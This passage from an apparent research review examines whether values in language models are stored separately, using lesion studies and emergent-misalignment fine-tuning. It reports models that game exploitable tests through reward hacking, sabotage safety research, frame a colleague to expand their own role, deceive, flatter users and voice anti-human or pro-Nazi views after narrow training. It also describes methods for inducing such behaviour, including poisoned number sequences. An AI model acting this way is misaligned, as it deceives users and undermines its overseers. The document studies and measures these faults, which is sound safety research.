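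Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against a theory that can't produce it. WB could no longer read made-up words but could still read real ones, which is hard to explain with some single-network models of reading because the rules are the most robust part of those models. The same reasoning applies to the four pictures of storage. A single intervention that changed refusal a great deal but left honesty and coding skill alone would be strong evidence against diffuse storage, unless refusal is just the most fragile of the three.

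### The choice of what to damage

Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology and tried to separate two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each attempt with an index of double dissociation that accounts for collateral damage. In networks with tanh units, removing individual units scored 0.00. Removing sets of perpendicular directions in the activations scored 0.37, and allowing directions that weren't perpendicular raised this to 0.47. In networks with softplus units, removing units alone scored 0.59.

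Someone who had damaged only units would have concluded that the tanh networks had no separable parts. The same would happen in the two-weight model with scores u + v and u − v. A missing double dissociation is therefore weak evidence of shared storage until the experimenter has damaged directions as well.

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For these models, they checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbors in each subspace shared its grammar or its meaning. They didn't test how removing either subspace changed what the models wrote, so this isn't yet a dissociation of behavior.

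### Shared heads in lesioned language models

Several recent studies damage language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack small grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches 11 models of 0.8 to 13 billion parameters for attention heads whose removal makes a reply resemble one type or the other. The search first removes each head alone and ranks the heads by how far each removal moves a classifier toward the desired type. It then removes heads in that order until the classifier gives that type a probability above 50%, and restores any that were unnecessary.

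Two large lesions would share some heads by chance. In a model with N heads, random lesions of m and n heads share mn/N on average, so lesions of 60 and 100 heads in a model with 1,024 would share about six. Thirteen pairs of Broca and Wernicke lesions, each pair from the same model and task, shared 517 heads in total, three times the number expected by chance. The overlap was statistically significant in 11 of the 13 pairs.

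Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overlap, but the shared heads might be ones that the model needs for writing anything coherent. The tests on other prompts support this explanation, since the lesions damaged replies generally but produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184. A lesion chosen to cause an unrelated fault, such as bad arithmetic, would have been a useful comparison. If it shared as many heads with the Broca lesion as the Wernicke lesion did, the overlap would not be evidence of anything specific to aphasia.

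The same study gets a clearer result by adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes. It derives the direction for each type by comparing patients' transcripts with healthy speakers'. Two experts labeled seven models' replies to new prompts, and the table gives the percentage of replies that at least one expert assigned to each type.

| Direction added | Labeled Broca's | Labeled Wernicke's |
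|---|---|---|
| Broca's | 58% | 12% |
| Wernicke's | 17% | 57% |

This is a crossover, even though the two directions are very similar (median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90). The arrangement resembles the one Chater described, in which a large part is common to the types and a small part distinguishes them.

### Targeted and random lesions

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, used random lesions as a control. They overwrote up to 2% of the components with random weights in OLMo and a related model, OLMoE, which sends each token to 8 of 64 small subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. Random lesions lowered the models' scores on a clinical language test, but targeted lesions of the same size lowered them more. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more damage than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two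 ended up about equal. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that OLMoE is more modular. But the comparison uses a single overall score, so the gap in OLMoE could just mean that the Wernicke lesions were more severe.

A random lesion of equal size may also be a poor match for a targeted one. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of attention weight from the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B, and in other runs removed the same number of weights at random. How much the effects differed depended on the measure. The targeted lesion cut replies to about a tenth of their normal length, while the random lesions hardly changed their length. But a scoring program found at least one symptom of aphasia in 80% of replies after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random ones.

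Roll and colleagues' main experiment, on five models of about 1 billion parameters, found that attention lesions and MLP lesions cause different symptoms. To check whether one kind was simply more severe, they also roughly matched the two kinds in two of the models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, by how much they changed the model's next-token predictions and, in a separate comparison, its final residual stream. The symptoms still differed, so severity alone is an unlikely explanation. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing weights from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so a spared behavior may only mean that the lesion was too small.

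A damaged model's close resemblance to a patient isn't evidence of location either. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), Yang, Guan and colleagues added noise to randomly chosen units in LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and asked it to name pictures. They searched 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and proportion of units. For 79.5% of 278 patients, at least one combination matched the patient's rates of correct answers and of all six kinds of error. Adding noise only to units that were especially active during naming worked no better.

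The best kind of control may be a second targeted lesion, which Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. In six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, they removed the 1% of weights that mattered most for English, Chinese or French in particular. They measured how well each model's activations predicted brain scans of people listening to a story in their native language. Each lesion mainly hurt predictions for speakers of the matching language. Since the lesions were the same size and were selected the same way, general damage can't easily explain why each affected a different group.

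They also removed a set of weights that mattered for all three languages, which reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60%. This drop is harder to interpret because a model with that much damage would fail nearly any test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lesion raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million.

### When is the inference sound?

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether honesty and refusal are separable in some model, and obtains these invented scores:

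| Intervention | Honesty | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Lesion X | 50 | 88 |
| Lesion Y | 87 | 40 |
| Random lesions | 86 | 85 |

The model is more honest after lesion Y than after lesion X, and refuses more after X than after Y. This crossover rules out a single resource on which both behaviors depend. The random lesions should change as many weights as it takes to alter the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as X and Y do. Here they do little harm to either behavior, so neither looks especially fragile. The experimenter should also vary the size of each lesion, since both behaviors decline as lesions grow and the crossover might appear only at one size. One set of prompts should be used to choose the lesions and another to score them.

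If the pattern holds up, the experimenter can conclude that one change to this model lowers honesty and largely spares refusal, and that another does the reverse. To claim that each value has its own machinery, the experimenter would also need to trace what the damaged parts do in the intact model. If the rows came from fine-tuning instead of lesions, the training sets would also have to differ only in the value they target, because any other difference between them could produce the crossover.

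Suppose instead that every lesion lowered both scores. This would support shared storage only if the scores fell together by more than they do under equally severe general damage, and if a search through both individual components and directions found no way to lower one score without the other.

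## How far does one narrow fault spread, and what does it leave alone?

Most of the behavioral evidence comes from studies of *emergent misalignment*, which is broadly harmful or malicious conduct that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Each study fills in part of a row of the interference matrix.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security hole, with no comment or warning. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time on new requests. They also asked both models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time,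 and the original never did. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others praised Nazi ideology.

GPT-4o also acted as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment, and the analysis excludes answers that score below 50 for coherence. The 20% figure depends on these cutoffs and on a small set of selected questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

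Models trained on secure code showed no similar effect, so practice at writing code isn't the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code also didn't become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind a reply matters, not just its content. This fits the idea of a shared character, since a conscientious teacher might write vulnerable code for a class but wouldn't slip it into a stranger's project. Another possible explanation is that training changed the weights less when the user asked for insecure code, because the model already assigned such code a fairly high probability and the loss was therefore lower. Comparing models whose weights had moved equally far would help to separate the two explanations.

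The remaining control was a jailbreak-tuned model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with such requests but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocent questions but still mostly refused openly harmful requests. This double dissociation between malice and compliance is hard to explain if a single direction from good to bad conduct controls both. It fits better with a separate mechanism for refusal and a shared character behind the rest of the model's behavior. However, the two training sets differed in much more than the value they targeted, so the result doesn't establish that malice and compliance have separate mechanisms.

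### Bad advice, and other models

Insecure code is a fairly weak cause of misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can study it. According to Betley and colleagues, models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which links the effect to internal features for a toxic persona, tested eight kinds of wrong advice on GPT-4o, from law to car maintenance. All eight caused a similar degree of misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more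 misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The spread is also easy to reduce by mixing ordinary chat into the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, made from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that were trained on an even mix of Turner and colleagues' datasets and ordinary chat. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

Betley and colleagues found that the effect is stronger in more capable models, rising from nearly absent in GPT-4o-mini to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Turner and colleagues saw it increase with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, but not in Gemma. A larger comparison from November 2026 found no clear relationship with size. A 14-billion-parameter model changed most, a 70-billion-parameter model came second, and Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B.

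### A matrix with eight columns

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, and it is the nearest thing to a full interference matrix for values. They trained adapters for eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers in mathematics. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior with 3,202 questions, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good replies.

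Because some bad behaviors were already common, they divided each change by the room left for an increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the deception questions before any fine-tuning, so the rate could rise by at most about 30 percentage points. It rose by about 12, which is a shift of roughly 0.4. The table averages these shifts over models and datasets.

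| Behavior | After bad examples | After matched good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear risk | 0.04 | −0.02 |

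General ability hardly changed. On tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, the bad examples lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points, while the good examples raised them by 0.1. No model's average refusal rate changed by more than 6.3 points. This is evidence against diffuse storage, which predicts that ability would change too. But the share of coherent answers fell in every model, by 27 points in Qwen3-8B, so there was some general damage. The shifts count only the answers that remained coherent.

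The good examples reduced deception and changed little else, but most of the other behaviors had little room to improve. The models expressed almost no anti-human sentiment to begin with, for instance, while their rates of deception started between 40% and 70%. The result therefore doesn't show that good conduct spreads to honesty in particular.

Most of the 13 datasets consist of wrong answers or bad advice, so the large rise in deception after training on them is less surprising than the increases in abusive content and anti-human sentiment. Those increases are better evidence of a broad effect, because giving a wrong answer about car repair has no obvious connection with insulting people or wanting power over them.

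#### Do the eight behaviors move as one?

Domingues and colleagues found that one weighted combination of the eight shifts, the first principal component, accounts for 77.5% of the variation. All eight behaviors contribute to it in the same direction, though deception and weapons-related risk follow it least closely.

This is weaker evidence for one shared value than it looks, because each dataset's average was subtracted before the calculation, leaving the variation between *models*. Ministral-3-14B had large shifts on most behaviors, and Qwen3.8-27B had none. A few such models would produce a dominant component even if every model stored the eight behaviors separately, because some models change more than others under the same training. To study storage, we would need to compare the rows within one model, after allowing for how strongly each dataset had changed it overall.

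There is another reason to doubt that deception and weapons risk are as independent as they appear. The automated judges agreed with human labels least on these two behaviors, and noisy scores would make a behavior look more independent than it is. For weapons risk, agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though each agreement estimate rests on a few dozen answers at most.

A single misalignment rate also hides differences in behavior. Domingues and colleagues asked all 104 fine-tuned models Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

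#### Rows that are nearly empty

Qwen3.8-27B's average shift was 0.001, compared with 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. This low average is weak evidence that Qwen3.8-27B stores its values unusually separately, because the model barely acquired the trained faults themselves, at least outside the subjects of the training examples. After training on hallucinated answers, its hallucination shift on new subjects was 0.000, while Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.974. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapter had little influence because it left an important part of this model's unusual architecture untouched.

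Some of Ministral-3-14B's apparent misalignment may come from damage to the model, or from fine-tuning on code of any kind. It lost 6.7 points of general ability, and training it on *secure* code produced a shift of 0.275, though this control shared few prompts with the insecure-code dataset.

### Training on examples with no harmful content

Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on number sequences, which are harmless in themselves. To create the data, they told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed that instruction before fine-tuning. Numbers such as 666 and 911 were common in the results. The fine-tuned models gave the most misaligned answers when a question had the same layout as the training prompts. Sequences from a GPT-4o without the evil instruction caused almost no misalignment.

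#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing the task as intended. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of supplying example replies. Models that learned to exploit the tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, as Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*.

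Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so that honest solutions failed, and hinted at tricks such as ending the program before the tests could run. Their measure of misalignment averages ten scores, including how often the model frames an innocent colleague to expand its own role. This average rose clearly, to between 0.25 and 0.36, in runs where the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it didn't.

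They then told the models in the training prompt that hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The models still hacked, but they were only about as misaligned as models that hadn't learned to hack. As with the insecure code requested for teaching, training on the same behavior led to much less misalignment elsewhere when the prompt made the behavior acceptable. The result may not hold everywhere, since another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

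Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the same justification in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model came to approve of hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than before, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's stated view of an act is therefore a poor guide to what training on that act will change.

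#### Warmth

Training for a pleasant manner has a narrower effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten exchanges. Error rates on factual and medical questions and on conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

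Refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same, and so did scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so fine-tuning in general can't explain the effect of warmth.

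In the matrix, warmth interferes with accuracy and resistance to flattery, but not with refusal. A single good-to-bad direction doesn't predict this pattern, since warmth isn't a vice. A character could explain it, because people who want to be kind often soften the truth. So could something simpler, such as a habit of opening with agreement, which would make a correction less likely to follow.

### Does a fault follow the topic or the task?

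In most of these experiments, the training examples and test questions differ in several ways at once. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated two of these differences, the prompt's topic and its task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), trained one model on bad replies for each of the 12 combinations, and tested every model on all 12.

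In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, misalignment spread fairly evenly across topics but unevenly across tasks. It was usually highest when the model was tested on the same task it was trained on. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Further training on good replies from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, though *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly quick recovery largely to the length of the replies.

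To control what the model had learned beforehand, Askin and colleagues also built an artificial world and trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on it from scratch. A prompt in this world names a task and then gives a sequence of hidden "steps", each written as a short string of tokens. The topic determines which steps can occur and which can follow which. The task determines which steps the model should repeat in its answer, and each task has two valid versions. For example, one version might require the last step of the sequence and the other the first.

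They trained the model to use the first version everywhere, then fine-tuned it on the second version for a single combination of topic and task. The second version is harmless but stands in for misalignment. It spread to other topics within the same task, but much less to other tasks, even on similar topics.

The fault also spread less in tasks the model had learned less well. This could be because harder tasks are harder to corrupt, so Askin and colleagues divided the spread by the size of the change in the trained combination. The relationship weakened but didn't disappear. They suggest that a well-learned task uses one computation for every topic, so changing it for one topic changes it for all, while a poorly learned task relies on separate habits for each topic. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only six tasks, and they didn't look inside the model for the shared computation.

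### Can we predict the spread in advance?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked whether the spread is visible in the model before fine-tuning. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They recorded the original model's activations on each prompt and measured how far those activations were from the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored how evil the model's answers were.

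The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, using models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73. It averaged −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts had not already been drawing more evil answers.

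The correlation of −0.73 is higher than the method would likely achieve on single prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before correlating them, which removes much of the noise, and they report the result from the layer that worked best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions from the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

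The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment results. Li and colleagues rewrote two datasets, one of bad medical advice and one of unpopular tastes (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos), as requests to complete a piece of code. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Betley and colleagues, however, found that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misalignment in all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected.

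Li and colleagues argue that these results refute the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they instructed four models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the first average is near zero partly because a correlation of −0.66 in one model offset +0.69 in another. The result does count against a complete switch to a character that behaves the same everywhere, but the model could still be adopting a character more readily in situations that resemble its training.

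### A shared value or a shared computation?

A little more calculus shows why the breadth of the spread can't settle this. Take one weight matrix W that turns an input x into an output Wx. Let d_A be the list of slopes of the loss on example A with respect to the numbers in that output, and let d_B be the slopes of the score on prompt B. The gradient for each weight is then an entry of d times an entry of x, and for a single token the inner product from the training-step formula becomes

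∇L_A · ∇s_B = (d_A · d_B)(x_A · x_B)

The second factor measures how similar the two inputs are inside the model. It depends on topic, task and layout, and may have nothing to do with values. If it is large, almost any new habit learned on A will affect B. This would explain why distance in the original model predicts the spread, and why a harmless change of convention spread through Askin and colleagues' artificial world.

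The first factor measures how much the two behaviors depend on similar changes to the output. Replacing bad replies with good ones on the same prompts changes this factor but not the inputs to the first layers. Domingues and colleagues' controls therefore show that the content of the replies matters, as well as the resemblance between prompts. But the content could matter because the model represents malice in the same way on every subject, or because bad replies share something shallower, such as unhedged instructions. A broad spread requires only that the product of the two factors be large for many prompts.

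A useful comparison would be to train the same model, on the same prompts, to adopt an arbitrary harmless habit such as ending every reply with a proverb. The experimenter would match the two kinds of training by how well the model learned each habit on new prompts of the same kind, then measure how far each habit spread to other topics and tasks. If malice spread no further than proverbs, a shared task computation would be enough to explain how widely it spread. If malice reached tasks that the proverbs did not, a shared value would be a good candidate to explain the difference.

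## Do separately trained models go wrong through the same parts?

Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips can become broadly misaligned. They might all share one internal change, or different changes might produce the same behavior. Researchers can't tell which from misalignment rates, so they have compared directions in the models' residual streams, finer features within those streams, and the attention heads that write to them.

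### Directions

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how Soligo and colleagues looked for a common direction in 2025. They subtracted a model organism's average activations on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. Scaled to length 1, this mean difference gives a direction v. To ablate it, one removes whatever part of the residual stream lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

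The stream's projection on v is then zero for every prompt. Adding a multiple of v to the stream instead (*steering*) made the original model misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports ablation figures for organisms made from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Soligo and colleagues measured the direction at layer 24 of one organism. Ablating it at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it only at layer 24 cut them to 4%. They also ablated the same direction in two organisms trained on different datasets with different setups, which removed 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in the other. A direction from one organism could hardly have this effect if the others had gone wrong in unrelated ways.

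The directions that they computed separately for each organism were also alike, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in a stream of this width typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because any two adapters for the same model might shift its activations in partly similar ways. In a stricter comparison, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* scores the agreement among the shifts in Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports organisms at 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Adapters trained on *good* advice in the same three subjects would be a stricter baseline still, because their training data would have the same format and tone.

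All these organisms started from the same model, so their agreement is no evidence that other models have such a direction. It also doesn't show that misalignment has only one dimension. Soligo and colleagues say a more complex representation is still possible, and they found further directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

An experiment on Llama-3.3-70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also suggests that more than one direction matters. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, well above its level before fine-tuning, but 21% to 24% of answers were still misaligned. Since the original honesty direction still worked,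 fine-tuning can't have changed it completely. But loss of honesty was evidently only part of the misalignment.

#### Why would separate runs converge?

According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues later found that models learn general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one subject, as measured by efficiency and stability. If so, training would tend to produce general misalignment even when the examples require only the narrow kind.

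Zhang and colleagues tried to get training to reach a different solution by changing the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice several times and looked for a run that fit the training data better than another run yet stayed better aligned on other subjects. The differences they found shrank as they scored more answers, which suggests that most of them were noise. None of the schedules rewarded the model for limiting its bad behavior to financial advice, so the experiment shows what ordinary training produces but leaves open whether a narrow solution exists.

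### Features

A mean-difference direction lumps together everything that distinguishes the misaligned replies from the aligned ones. A sparse autoencoder can separate some of it. This is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Leaving out a constant, the approximation is

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

where each d is the direction of one feature and each f is how active that feature is. The network must set nearly all the f's to zero, and in practice this often gives features that people can recognize, such as sarcasm.

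OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o before post-training. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features and uses 64 of them for each token. The paper then ran 44 prompts through the finished GPT-4o and through nine fine-tuned versions that had become misaligned, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned versions. It steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

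To interpret these ten features, the team looked at the texts that activated each one most. The feature with the tenth-largest rise, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Several others respond to sarcasm, including one that responds to long passages of satirically bad advice.

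Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The same features worked across models trained on different subjects. Among the models trained on synthetic advice and code, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The rise was visible even in models trained with 5% bad examples, which still scored 0% for misalignment.

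However, the models rely on these features in different proportions. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to strengthen features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. The features also have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviors as any fine-tuned model. This is evidence against a single direction from good to bad conduct, and it fits better with a blend of several characters. Different blends could also explain why Domingues and colleagues found such different behavior in models with similar misalignment rates.

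Some bad answers don't seem to involve the toxic persona feature. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o for a few steps on answers and code written by people, and it began to give some misaligned answers even when the data was harmless. The feature was not very active in these models. The misaligned answers appeared along with incoherent ones, so they may be a by-product of general damage to the model. An experimenter who didn't check for coherence could easily confuse this effect with misalignment that involves the feature.

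#### Open models

Other researchers partly replicated these results in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training both on bad medical advice. They found features for fictional villains, cruelty and psychological manipulation. Removing ten features from a single layer reduced misalignment in each model but didn't eliminate it. Many of the features also became stronger after training on *good* medical advice, though usually by less, so fine-tuning of any kind may cause part of the increase.

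Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran a more demanding test, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By comparing the original model with a version trained on bad financial advice, they found 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the fine-tuned version. They then trained new copies of the original on bad advice, with an added penalty for strengthening those features:

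L_total = L + λ Σ_k max(0, f_k − f_k,original)²

L is the usual training loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and f_k,original is the activity of feature k in the original model on the same text. A feature costs nothing unless it rises above its original level. (For features that *fall* as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to a fall instead.)

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the same 20 features when training on six subjects. At a suitable strength, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average. The models gave the bad advice they were meant to learn only about 4% less often, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because they had risen, worked less well or not at all. So features found with financial advice also control most of the misalignment caused by bad advice on other subjects.

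These results also show that the model can learn to give bad advice about one subject without becoming misaligned in general, with only slightly higher training loss. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back despite the penalty, even when they froze all the layers after the penalized one. A new search then found other features in the same layer that could also cause misalignment. The original 20 features seem to be the easiest route to misalignment in this model, but not the only one.

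### Attention heads

Different attention heads and MLPs can write the same direction, so models that share a direction may produce it with different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir investigated this with three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They computed a mean-difference direction for each adapted model and chose to measure it at layer 23 of 36.

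To rate a head, they ran the original model on a prompt but replaced that head's output with the same head's output from the organism. They measured how far this turned the stream at layer 23 toward the organism's misalignment direction. They rated all 368 heads in the earlier layers this way and listed the top five for each organism. Three heads appeared on all three lists, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

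Three random lists of five heads, drawn from all 368, would have 5³/368², or about 0.001, heads in common on average. This comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because heads just before layer 23 are likely to affect it more than heads near the input. Every head on the lists comes from layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. Random lists from those layers would still share about 0.014 heads on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap.

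#### Do the heads affect what the models write?

Next, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each organism's own top five heads with the original model's while the organism wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads, with the same number in each layer as the top five. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Organism | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
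|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the top five heads lowered misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets did, and the answers were no less coherent. In the financial and sports organisms, these heads, fewer than 1% of the model's total, accounted for about three-quarters of the misalignment. The medical organism kept more than half of its misalignment, so other components must matter there. The size of the top five's advantage over the random sets is also uncertain in that organism, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

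#### The transfer test

The replacement test used each organism's own five heads, so it doesn't show that the three shared heads do the same job in every organism. To test that, Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the shared heads from one organism (the donor) into another (the target). They used fixed pairs of replies, one misaligned and one aligned. Their preference score S is the average log-probability per token of the misaligned reply minus that of the aligned reply, so a higher S means a stronger leaning toward the misaligned one. The share of the heads' effect that the donor restores is

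R = (S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original)

All three scores are measured on the target, with the outputs of its shared heads taken from the donor, the original model or the target itself. If R is 1, the donor's heads affect the preference as much as the target's own.

For example, the financial organism had an average score of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical organism's. The medical heads thus restored 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or 58%. Haseeb and Tahir instead calculated R for each prompt and averaged the results, which gives 0.59 for this pairing, the lowest of the six. The highest was 1.19, from sports to medical. R was positive on every prompt they counted but ranged from 0.02 to 2.73.

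A model trained on good medical advice would have been a useful extra donor. If its heads had also restored the preference, the shared effect would have come from training on advice in general. Haseeb and Tahir did train such a model, and replacing its counterparts of the medical organism's top five heads barely changed its score (from −0.151 to −0.147). These heads therefore seem to do little to favor misaligned replies in the harmless model, but transferring heads from that model would have been a more direct test.

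#### How far can we trust the result?

The writing and transfer tests used only nine prompts. The writing test drew 16 answers to each, so its rates are fairly precise for those prompts but may not hold for others. Haseeb and Tahir trained only one model on each dataset, so we don't know whether the same heads would come up in a second run.

The lists could also look more alike than they should because the same 50 reply pairs, all written by the medical organism, defined the misalignment direction in every organism. If the misaligned replies were blunter than the aligned ones, for example, all three directions would have included bluntness, and heads that affect bluntness would have received higher ratings. The shared pairs don't easily explain why replacing the heads reduced misalignment in newly written answers, unless the automated judge's scores depended on tone.

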